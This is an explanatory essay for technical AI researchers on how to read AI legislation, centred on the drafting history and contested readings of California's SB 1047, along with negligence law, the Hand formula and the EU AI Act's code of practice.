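# Technical AI researchers at work on law: reading, drafting and negotiating AI legislation

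## What technical researchers need to know about how law is made

Machine learning researchers now regularly take part in making AI law. They have helped legislators write bills, signed open letters for and against them, and chaired the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most have no legal training. In 2024, before deciding whether to sign a letter supporting California's SB 1047, one AI researcher read the whole bill to avoid relying on the opinions of people nearby. The researcher then checked two terms, "reasonable care" and "materially contribute", with a law professor. One of the bill's sponsors had recommended the professor, who had not been directly involved in drafting the bill or lobbying for it. The researcher would have preferred a completely independent lawyer, but that was too expensive and there wasn't enough time.

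SB 1047 would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, at first those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) required these developers to write a safety and security protocol (a plan for testing and safeguards) before training began, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. These duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. No court ever interpreted it, so arguments about what it would have required can rest only on its text.

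The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out in broad terms the duties of companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Providers of the most capable models must, for example, assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The EU code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, spells out steps by which a company can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company is bound by its duties under the Act whether or not it signs. A company that signs can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that doesn't sign has to show it some other way.

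### Kinds of legal text

| Text | Who makes it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Creates duties, rights and penalties, and gives agencies their powers |
| Agency regulation | An agency, under powers from a statute | Binds much as a statute does, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers |
| Guidance | An agency or advisory body | Sets out a recommended practice or a reading of the law; departing from it is not in itself a breach |
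| Code of practice | Under the AI Act, experts working with companies and officials | Offers a voluntary way to show compliance |
| Technical standard | A standards body, such as ISO | Binds nobody until a statute or contract gives it force |
| Treaty | States | Binds the states that ratify it; companies mostly meet it through national law |

The word "regulation" means different things in EU and US law. The AI Act is formally a "Regulation", which in the EU means legislation that applies directly in every member state. In the United States, a regulation is a rule made by an agency, and it ranks below a statute.

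These categories can also overlap, as they did in SB 1047. The bill would have empowered California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding regulations on audits, and separately required it to issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The audit regulations would have had to be consistent, at a minimum, with guidance from two federal bodies, the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nonbinding federal guidance would therefore have set a minimum standard for binding state rules. Developers would also have had to "consider" applicable guidance from the same bodies. On the face of the text, a developer could have met this requirement by reading the NIST guidance and rejecting it for good reasons, but not by leaving it unread.

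### Who enforces a law

In a civil case, the plaintiff, who may be an injured person, a company or a public official, asks the court for money or for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. In American courts, the plaintiff must usually show that the claim is more likely true than not. Only the state can prosecute a criminal case, in California usually through a county's district attorney, who must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Only criminal cases can lead to prison. In regulatory enforcement, an agency uses its statutory powers to demand documents, issue orders or impose fines, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models this way.

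SB 1047 relied on civil enforcement. The Attorney General could sue for penalties, damages and injunctions, and employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger could ask a court for an order of their own. The Government Operations Agency wrote rules but had no power to fine a developer. A "civil penalty" is a sum that a defendant owes after losing a civil case, not a punishment for a crime. The definition of critical harm does refer to the Penal Code. One kind of critical harm was serious damage from a model acting with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime. The definition uses criminal law only to assess the model's behaviour and does not create criminal liability for anyone.

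A statute is also rarely the only law on its subject. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 listed section 1714(a) of the Civil Code among existing laws. That section makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. Someone injured by an AI system could already sue its developer for negligence under that section, and SB 1047 expressly left existing remedies in place. People who could not sue under the bill might therefore still be able to sue an AI developer.

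### The parts of a bill

The legal effect of a sentence in a bill depends on where it appears. SB 1047 began with legislative findings, including that future AI might help people create weapons of mass destruction. Findings impose no duties, but they can influence how a court reads an ambiguous phrase. This was especially so in SB 1047, because a closing section called for liberal construction to carry out the act's purposes.

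The definitions come next, and much of a bill's effect depends on them. SB 1047 defined a "developer" as someone who trained a "covered model", so a company whose models all fell below the thresholds was not a developer under the bill, however dangerous its work. A defined term works like a variable in a program, and the reader has to substitute the definition at each use. This isn't possible for terms the drafters left undefined, such as "mass casualties", which had no number attached. A court would have had to decide what it meant.

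The duties come next, in sentences that use "shall" or "shall not". Some of the duties in SB 1047 were absolute. Before training a model, a developer had to implement the capability to shut it down promptly, and an honest effort that fell short would still have been a breach. Other duties required only "reasonable care", for instance in putting appropriate safeguards in place, so compliance would have depended on what a reasonable developer would have done.

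After the enforcement clauses, SB 1047 turned to delegated powers, which let someone other than the legislature fill in or update the law. By January 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency was to revise the computing thresholds by regulation. The $100 million figure stayed in the statute, out of the agency's reach apart from adjustment for inflation. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the agency's rules before they took effect. (The researcher who signed the letter took the board to be the body that set the thresholds, an easy slip, but one that could send a person with evidence about thresholds to the wrong office.)

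A summary that is not part of the law appears above all of this on the first page. California's Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan office that drafts bills for legislators, writes this summary, called the digest, for each bill. According to *The Legislative Counsel’s Digest* (Micheli, 2020), the deputy who drafted the bill prepares the digest, the deputy who drafts any substantial amendment revises it, and the office keeps sole control of the wording, although lobbyists sometimes try to change it. An annotated sample bill in the California State Senate's citizens' guide, *The Legislative Process*, separates the digest from the "actual language that will be codified".

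SB 1047's digest is more than two pages long, but it doesn't include a computing threshold, a dollar figure, a penalty amount or the phrase "reasonable care". It describes a covered model only "as defined" and the Attorney General's lawsuit only "as provided". A researcher who read only the digest could not have worked out whether the bill applied to their employer.

California's courts also rank a bill's text above its digest. The National Law Review's *California Courts and the Use of Legislative Intent Materials* (2019) sets out the state Supreme Court's rule that a court starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, which governs if they are unambiguous. The court looks at outside evidence of legislative intent only if the language has more than one reasonable reading. In a 2005 case, *Kaufman & Broad v. Performance Plastering*, an appeal court accepted the digest, committee analyses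 and earlier versions of the bill as evidence. It excluded letters urging the governor to sign, as well as press releases that the bill's author never put before the whole legislature. A researcher should therefore put little weight on a legislator's private assurance that a clause will never apply to them. The National Law Review article disagrees with the courts about which evidence should count, on the ground that few legislators read the analyses and the author knows best why a word is in the bill. European courts consider context sooner, reading an EU law's words together with its purpose and its recitals, the numbered statements at its start.

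### How much law a researcher needs

Sociologists of science call this level of knowledge interactional expertise. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, defined it as enough knowledge to "interact interestingly" with a field's specialists and analyse what they do, and distinguished it from contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the field. The term came out of Harry Collins's fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists. By 2000 he could hold a heated technical argument about detector noise with the director of LIGO, the American detector project, without being a physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) restated the idea more strictly, making conversation the test rather than practical accomplishment, and immersion in the specialists' talk the way to acquire the expertise. They also suggest that such knowledge decays or becomes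 distorted when people lose touch with practitioners.

For AI legislation, this would mean being able to discuss a clause with a legislative lawyer, ask whether "materially enable" is narrower than "help", follow the answer, and notice when an amendment changes it. A researcher would not need to be able to draft the clause or defend it in court. One consultation with a professor falls well short of that standard. Collins and Evans warn against an "interactional expertise lite", in which people use the label to justify joining technical debates when they have no other grounds for doing so.

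A legislature's lawyers could learn enough machine learning to combine the two fields' knowledge, instead of researchers learning law. Collins and Evans discuss a similar choice in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached the hills. Sheep farmers there knew things about their animals and land that the government's scientists needed, but the scientists were reluctant to learn from them. Only one group had to understand the other's language for their knowledge to be combined, and whichever group did would be responsible for combining it properly. Collins and Evans also separate political rights from expertise, so people don't need expertise to support or oppose a bill. A researcher can sign a letter simply because they want AI regulated, but expertise matters if the letter includes a claim about what a clause requires.

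In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) defines epistemic trespassers as people competent in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack competence. His first example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Trespassers don't have enough of the relevant evidence, or lack the skill to interpret it. Ballantyne thinks the problem is common because many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer draws on two or more fields. Much of AI law raises questions that are both legal and technical. For example, whether the publisher of a freely downloadable model could comply with a shutdown duty depends on what the duty legally covers and on what the publisher can technically do about copies on other people's machines.

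Legal bodies can also make mistakes when they judge technical questions. *SoK* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025) describes a case from European privacy law, which requires that anonymised data not allow "singling out", meaning isolating one person's record. An EU advisory body had said in its guidance that k-anonymity, a technique that makes each record look the same as several others, removed that risk. Two computer scientists, Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, then defined singling out mathematically and proved that k-anonymous data can fail to prevent it.

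Ballantyne separates investigating a question in another field, which is often fine, from holding confident opinions about it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are somewhat more permissive about the opinions, but say a justified trespasser must know how and to whom to defer. By these standards, the researcher with the letter did fairly well, investigating by reading the bill and deferring by taking two terms to a law professor. The weak point is that a sponsor of the bill had supplied the professor's name.

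### Telling a misreading from a legal dispute

The courts' plain-meaning rule can also be used to test researchers' claims about a law. The test is to read the text as it stood on the day of the claim, with the definitions substituted in, and check whether the words permit what the person said. If no reasonable reading permits it, the claim is a misreading, but if the claim rests on one of several reasonable readings, there is a genuine dispute. Lawyers also argue about whether a phrase is ambiguous at all, so it is fairest to treat doubtful cases as disputes. The test does not apply to forecasts, such as a prediction that a bill will drive start-ups out of California, because the text cannot show whether they are wrong.

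The date matters because a statement about SB 1047 that was accurate in July could be false by September. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions of the bill between 5 June and 22 August, followed by the enrolled version, the final text that went to the governor.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. In an online discussion, one critic took this to mean that a developer could be liable for public information that an ordinary person would not know. That is a misreading, because the exclusion depends on what an ordinary person can access, not what they know. The researcher who signed the letter had made the opposite error, summarising the exclusion as if it covered anything publicly accessible and leaving out the reference to an ordinary person.

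One genuine dispute concerns the AI Act's rule that providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated content, with an exception for systems that assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input. Feigenbaum and Weitzner cite an analysis by Kristof Meding and Christoph Sorge, who applied the exception to Google's "best take", a popular function that combines the best faces from several shots into one group photo. They found it unclear how the exception could cover the function. A researcher could cite the Act's wording to call the result either standard editing or a substantial alteration.

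## Reading a bill: whom it covers and what it requires

The first step in reading a bill is to find the text that was current on the day a claim was made, because the plain-meaning test applies to that text. The reader then reads the definitions, works through the duties with each defined term replaced by its definition, and finishes with the exceptions and the dates. Many of the public errors about SB 1047, on both sides, came from skipping one of these steps.

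### Finding the current version

LegiScan lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between 20 March and 22 August 2024. Several changed basic points, including how the bill treated fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data).

| Version | Covered models | "Full shutdown" | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with enough computing to match what such a model could do in 2024 | Stopping the model and every copy on computers in a person's custody, control or possession | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology |
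| 5 June | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing | Much the same, with an exception for models under standard, non-negotiated licences | The same |
| 20 June | As on 5 June, plus models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Stopping training, "a covered model", or derivatives controlled by a developer | The Division, moved to the Government Operations Agency under a five-member board |
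| Final | As on 20 June, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | Stopping training, and covered models and derivatives controlled by a developer | The agency and a nine-member board, with no Division |

Even the names of central concepts changed. In the California Legislature's text of 8 April, a developer could avoid various duties by making a "positive safety determination" before training, which meant finding that the model would have no hazardous capability. By 5 June this had become a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to judge a model before it existed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) found the arrangement confusing and removed the exemption in its amendments of 20 June.

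A correct statement could go out of date just as fast. In May, Mowshowitz wrote in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that people who build on another company's model had no duties under the bill: "A derivative model never counts." That was accurate, because the May text treated a model as a derivative however much further training it received. Mowshowitz called this a loophole and proposed a limit of 25% of the original training compute, or 10²⁶ operations if that was lower. The 5 June version set the limit at 25%, and the 20 June version replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so within weeks his statement was wrong for anyone who fine-tuned on that scale.

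Finding the right version of a bill can be hard. California prints amended bills with deletions struck through and additions in italics, but plain-text copies lose this formatting. In one such copy of the California Legislature's 5 June text, a developer "can reasonably exclude the possibility provide reasonable assurance" that a model is safe. The first phrase is the old standard and the second is its replacement, and a search of the page would find either one.

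### Three developers under the final text

Until 2027, the final text covered a model if someone trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost above $100 million, or made it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations that cost more than $10 million. A "developer" was a person who did either of these things, and nearly all the safety duties fell on developers. The main exception was that operators of large computing clusters had to check the identity and intentions of customers using enough computing to train a covered model.

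A start-up that builds a product on a freely downloadable model first has to ask whether the bill covers that model. In July 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) wrote that no existing model was covered, the largest being Google's Gemini Ultra at an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning an uncovered model would not have made the start-up a developer unless the extra training itself passed 10²⁶ operations and $100 million. If the model was covered, the start-up became a developer only by crossing both fine-tuning thresholds. At the price implied by the bill's main thresholds, $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $30 million. Below that level the start-up could fine-tune the model, connect it to other software and sell the result with no safety duties under the bill.

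The definitions also left a gap for copies fine-tuned at lower cost. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties about derivatives did not apply to it. A court might still have found that the original model "materially enabled" harm the copy caused, especially as the bill called for liberal construction.

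A university lab would very rarely reach the thresholds. Testing someone else's covered model, or studying how it works inside, is not training it. Donated computing would not have kept a lab below the line, because the bill priced computing at average market rates for cloud services, whatever the lab paid. The lab would also have needed to check how the bill defined "person" rather than rely on the word's ordinary meaning. The definition listed individuals, companies and "any other nongovernmental organization". Stanford, a private university, was therefore a person, while the University of California, a state institution, arguably was not and so could not have been a developer.

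Whether a company training a $150 million model is covered depends on how much of that money it spends on computing, because salaries and data don't count towards the threshold. A company that spent $90 million on computing and $60 million on everything else would not be covered. If it spent the whole $150 million on computing, at the price used above, the training run would come to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the company would be a developer.

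Before training, it would then have to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish its safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Within 30 days of first release, and every year afterwards, it would have to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

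Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, argued that nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered, so developers would have to build a shutdown mechanism into every model (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). This is a fair concern for projects that grow unexpectedly. But a company about to buy $100 million of computing has a budget for it, and the bill measured the cost using the developer's reasonable assessment of prices on the day training started.

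The exceptions and dates come last. The safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal government contract. In 2027, the Government Operations Agency's figures were due to replace the bill's thresholds for computing operations, or later if the agency was late. A company planning a training run for 2028 therefore could not have learned from the bill alone whether it would be covered.

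### The claims that start-ups and academics were covered

On 6 August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet image dataset, attacked the bill in Fortune (2024). She wrote that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" could not predict every possible use of their models, and that the bill would hamstring academic research. Under the main definition in the 3 July version, which was then current, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). No budding coder trains such a model, so this part of Li's argument is a misreading. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told her that her account did not fit his understanding of what the bill called for.

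Her point about academic research, by contrast, is a forecast, so reading the bill can't refute it. The bill put no duties on an ordinary university lab, but labs work with models that large companies give away, and the companies might have given away fewer under the bill.

According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of SB 1047 was that it applied directly to small businesses, start-ups and academics. Its examples include Li and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association. The association had warned that the bill would expose "new model developers" to severe penalties. Brookings is a little unfair to the association, because the phrase could mean developers of new models, and the warning is true of the largest of those. It is misleading if the phrase means newcomers to the industry.

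Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful argument from the text in its reply to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) had told the firm on 1 July that the bill didn't cover start-ups, because "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered". The firm replied on 2 August, in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, that the bill also covered fine-tuning, whatever it cost.

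The firm was right about this. The text then in force covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with no minimum cost. Wiener mentioned fine-tuning elsewhere in his letter but left it out of the sentence that the firm attacked. The Assembly committee made the same mistake in the opening pages of its analysis, where it said the requirements affect only models costing over $100 million. The committee's list of provisions, a page later, includes fine-tuned models without a dollar figure. Every covered fine-tuned model descends from one that cost $100 million, but the company doing the fine-tuning would not have been the one that spent it.

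The June text also posed a risk to start-ups because it let the Frontier Model Division change the fine-tuning threshold by regulation from 2027. With no minimum price in the bill, the Division could have set the threshold low enough to catch small companies. Andreessen Horowitz overstated this when it wrote that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the process. The Division's rules had to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards, and to apply to models posing the greatest risk. But these limits were loose, and start-ups had some reason to worry until the August amendments added the $10 million minimum.

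The letter's argument about derivatives fails, however. The firm correctly observed that the definition of "covered model derivative" had no threshold for changes other than fine-tuning, but it wrongly concluded that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The definition itself imposed no duties. The duties fell on developers, and under the June text a person became a developer only by training a covered model or by fine-tuning one with enough computing. The derivatives clause was meant to make the original developer responsible for copies and modified versions of its model. The firm had read the definition without checking who had duties under the bill. Law-firm summaries could encourage the same mistake. Foley & Lardner wrote that most of the bill's provisions "extend to" derivatives, without adding in that sentence whose duties they were.

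The firm also counted at least three existing models above the 3 × 10²⁵ threshold, including Gemini Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and predicted that the number of models covered by the law would at least triple within a year. But that threshold applied to computing used to fine-tune a covered model. These models had been trained from scratch, and no covered models existed yet.

Wiener also said that start-ups weren't covered, but the bill contained no exemption for them, and a company's age and headcount made no difference. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that several start-ups it funded had raised well over $100 million to train models. This doesn't show that any of them would have been covered, because the bill looked at computing spent on a single model, not money raised. But a start-up that spent that much on a large enough training run would have counted as a developer. Wiener was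 more careful about fine-tuning in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), written to Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August. He now included derivative models "overhauled at significant expense", but he repeated that the bill did not apply to start-ups.

### The "full shutdown" dispute

The duty to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" worried people who publish open models, because a company cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. In the spring, some readers missed the bill's definition of the term and thought the duty covered every copy in existence. Mowshowitz answered by quoting the definition, which covered only copies on computers in a person's "custody, control, or possession".

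The 5 June version added a further exception for models obtained under a licence that the licensor did not grant "on a discretionary basis", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Open-source licences generally fit this description, since anyone can use the model on the same terms. The Chamber of Commerce still complained that the exclusions were hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

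The Assembly committee then tried to simplify the definition. The 20 June version defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training, "a covered model" itself, or every derivative "controlled by a developer". It dropped the words about custody and the licence exception. The phrase "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to covered models. Yet in the introduction to the same document, the committee assured the open-source community that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for models "they themselves control". Readers could therefore reach opposite views of the bill, depending on whether they relied on the introduction or the definition.

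Andreessen Horowitz relied on the definition to argue that the duty applied to all covered models, whether or not the developer controlled them. This is a respectable legal argument, because courts often presume that when drafters put a condition in one item of a list but not the next, they left it out deliberately.

Another definition in the bill gave good grounds for a narrower reading. A "covered model derivative" included an unmodified copy of a covered model, so a downloaded copy was a derivative, and the shutdown duty reached it only if a developer controlled it. "A covered model" would then mean the original on the developer's own machines. This reading seems better, because the wider one, which counts downloaded copies as covered models, makes the category of unmodified copies nearly redundant. A court that found the wording ambiguous could also have consulted the committee's analysis,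 which supports the narrower reading. Still, the wording allowed the wider one.

Li's article appeared four days after the firm's letter. She argued that the "kill switch" would shackle open-source development. Brookings reports her as claiming that it would kill open-source AI, because developers lose control of a model once they release it. Brookings found it ambiguous whether this misrepresented the bill, for much the same reasons. Her argument depended on the wider reading of a badly drafted definition, so it is a genuine dispute, unlike her claim about budding coders.

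Wiener's reading was reasonable as well, but he exaggerated how clear the bill was. In his July letter he wrote that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and in August he told Lofgren that the bill "is clear" on this. But the June amendment had removed the clearest words on the subject. Later in August the legislature added "controlled by a developer" to covered models too. It also changed "any of the following" to "all of the following". Read strictly, the earlier wording might have let a developer comply by being able to stop only one item on the list.

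After these changes, nobody could reasonably read the duty as covering copies outside a developer's control, but some lawyers still made that mistake. While the bill was awaiting the governor's decision, the law professor Mark Lemley said in Stanford Law School's interview *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that companies releasing open-source code could not track changes to it or ensure that an "off switch" was effective. The final text did not require them to keep an off switch on released copies.

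Lemley's remark about tracking changes had more merit. In the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, the duties on cybersecurity and incident reporting and the definition of full shutdown cover a model's derivatives only if they are "controlled by the developer". That limit is missing from the duty to take reasonable care that derivatives don't pose unreasonable risks of critical harm, and from the ban on releasing a model when there is an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative will cause or materially enable such harm. A company that published a covered model would therefore have had to consider at least some of the things strangers might do with it. These two clauses gave critics a much stronger case that the bill would restrict open models than the shutdown duty did.

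### What the Frontier Model Division could do

The most extreme claims about the bill were about the Frontier Model Division, an office that earlier versions would have created to oversee developers. Mowshowitz quotes several from Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group. Its executive director, Brian Chau, wrote that the bill concentrated power, "even military power", in the Division. In a call to action, the group said the Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research".

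No version gave the Division such powers. Under the June text it reviewed developers' certifications, published anonymised incident reports, issued guidance, charged fees and advised the Attorney General about possible violations. Only the Attorney General could take a developer to court for breaking the bill's rules. Someone could be jailed only for perjury, for knowingly lying in a certification, and the Division could not prosecute it. The Division's closest thing to an emergency power was a duty to describe which AI incidents might amount to a state of emergency and to set up a committee to advise the governor, who would decide whether to proclaim one.

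American lawyers use "police power" to mean a state's general authority to protect health and safety, and almost any safety law is an exercise of that authority. The group meant something else, as its talk of jail shows.

Mowshowitz, though, made the Division sound weaker than it was. He listed its tasks, such as issuing guidance and processing certifications, ended the list with "That's all", and answered "No" to the question of whether the bill created a new regulatory agency. Guidance is usually advice, but the spring text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", and it defined "covered guidance" to include the Division's. The Division could therefore have added to developers' duties without making a formal regulation. Mowshowitz mentioned this requirement earlier in the article but did not connect it to the Division's powers.

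The 20 June version reduced the duty to considering the guidance. It also gave the Division new powers to set the computing thresholds from 2027 and to accredit the auditors whose certificates developers would need from 2028. Because the Division would now help decide whom the bill covered and how strictly it applied, the Assembly committee placed it under a board. By then "regulator" was a fair description of the Division. The August amendments abolished the Division and gave its remaining rule-making work to the Government Operations Agency.

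Some opponents were still working from an older version of the bill. CalChamber's article on Li's criticisms, *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, placed the Division in the Department of Technology, although the bill had moved it elsewhere on 20 June. The article also quoted a requirement that cluster operators assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model. The June amendments had changed that word to "train", so an operator relying on the article would have asked customers the wrong question.

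## Judging what a liability standard demands

Once a reader knows that a bill covers a company, they need to work out how much it requires the company to do. That often depends on a short phrase, such as "reasonable care", that courts have long interpreted. Opponents of SB 1047 read its standard as a demand for proof of safety, while some supporters thought it did little more than restate existing law. Checking either claim requires some knowledge of how liability works.

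### How negligence works

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Suppose a developer releases a model, criminals use it to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family sues the developer.

Duty is usually the easiest step in California, because courts make exceptions to the general duty in section 1714(a) of the Civil Code only for clear policy reasons. To show breach, the family has to name something a reasonable developer would have done and this one didn't, such as testing the model's hacking ability. The court looks at what the developer knew or should have known at the time, so a danger nobody could have foreseen doesn't count against the developer.

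Causation has two parts. The family must show that the breach made a difference, which is hard if the criminals could have got the same code from another model. The death must also not be too remote a consequence of the breach. A third party's crime sometimes breaks the link between a careless act and the harm, but usually not if the risk of that crime was what made the act careless. Finally, negligence requires damage, so nobody has a claim against a developer who skips every test if no harm follows.

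### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to make breach precise comes from a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*. The barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the employee responsible for it was away, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

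B < P × L

If a precaution only reduces a risk, P stands for the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance that criminals will use its new model in a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. More testing and stronger safeguards would cost $5 million and cut the chance to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.015 × $500 million, or $7.5 million, so the developer must take the precaution. But B includes everything given up by taking the precaution. If the delay also deprives the company and its users of $4 million in benefits, B rises to $9 million and the developer may release the model without the extra work.

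The result depends heavily on the 2%, which nobody can measure. If the true chances were ten times smaller, the precaution would be worth only $750,000. The problem gets worse with larger disasters. If an engineered pandemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. A $10 million precaution would pay for itself if it cut the pandemic's probability by one in a million, a difference far too small for any test of a language model to detect.

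Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Hand wrote in 1949 that care was the only one of these factors a court could ever estimate in numbers, and often it couldn't estimate even that. A California jury decides what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, using evidence such as expert testimony, safety standards and the defendant's internal documents. The jury can also consider industry practice, but that doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although most tugs didn't carry them. For a researcher, the formula is useful mainly as a reminder that someone can take reasonable care and still leave some risk, and that reasonable care means more precaution when more is at stake.

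### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove breach. A company that demolishes a building with explosives must pay for harm to its neighbours even if it took every reasonable precaution, although the neighbours still have to prove that they were harmed and that the demolition caused it. Courts traditionally apply this rule to a short list of unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals.

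Lawyers often call product liability strict as well, but the plaintiff normally has to prove that the product was defective. The defect may be a fault in one item, a bad design or a missing warning. Design cases rely on much of the same reasoning as negligence cases, because a common test weighs a design's risks against its benefits and the cost of a safer alternative. Under California's version of that test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant has to justify the design.

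It is less clear whether an AI model is a product. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court in *Garcia v. Character.AI* allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, which is not a finding that the chatbot was defective. The article also raises the technical problem that product law assumes a fixed design, while a system that keeps learning after release can be safe at launch and harmful later. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill from 2025, would write product liability for AI into statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the bill's grounds for holding developers liable.

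### The claim that developers had to prove safety

Many opponents of SB 1047 described it as something harsher than a strict liability or product liability bill, though it was neither. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (June 2024) claimed that the bill "would require developers to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", even before training began. The letter based this claim on the bill's limited duty exemption.

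The 5 June text doesn't support them. The exemption was optional, and a developer that couldn't claim it could still train the model with safeguards in place, unless an unreasonable risk remained. To claim the exemption, the developer had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model didn't have a hazardous capability and wouldn't come close to having one. The California Legislature had just amended the bill to specify that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that got this wrong in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties.

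Opponents had a better case before 5 June. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the March text, gives the original standard as whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Excluding a possibility sounds close to certainty, and the analysis doesn't define how far "reasonably" softened it. A researcher who objected in April that no test could exclude a possibility had a fair point about a badly chosen phrase. Even then, a developer who failed to meet the standard had to add safeguards but was not automatically barred from training.

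A group of Caltech researchers who opposed the bill made a technical version of this complaint, and Brookings quotes them as calling the necessary degree of confidence "virtually impossible". They were right about the technology, since tests can reveal a dangerous capability but can't show that no prompt, tool or further training will ever bring one out. Judging by Brookings's account of their letter, though, they misread the bill and objected to a standard it didn't contain. Brookings points out that when they released the letter, the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly ruled out certainty as the standard.

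Supporters sometimes used the same vocabulary. Mowshowitz opens an article on the fury over the bill by saying that companies would have to "take steps to guarantee their safety" before releasing models. Taking steps to guarantee safety demands less than guaranteeing it, but a reader could easily remember only the word "guarantee".

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The bill's central test changed three times, and the changes affected both the standard and what it applied to.

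| Version | Standard | What the developer had to address |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | Any hazardous capability, or anything close to one |
| 5 June | Reasonable assurance | That the model has no hazardous capability and won't come close to one |
| 20 June | Reasonable assurance | That the developer won't produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm |
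| Final | Reasonable care | To avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm |

The first two rows give the test for avoiding the safeguards, and the last two give the test for the safety and security protocol that every covered developer had to write. The 20 June change attracted less attention than the later switch to reasonable care, but it may have mattered as much. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the protocol now had to give reasonable assurance only against "unreasonable risk". Anyone who still spoke of guarantees after that overlooked both that the assurance only had to be reasonable and that it only had to cover unreasonable risk. A model capable of helping to design a virus can still pose little risk if the developer controls who uses it.

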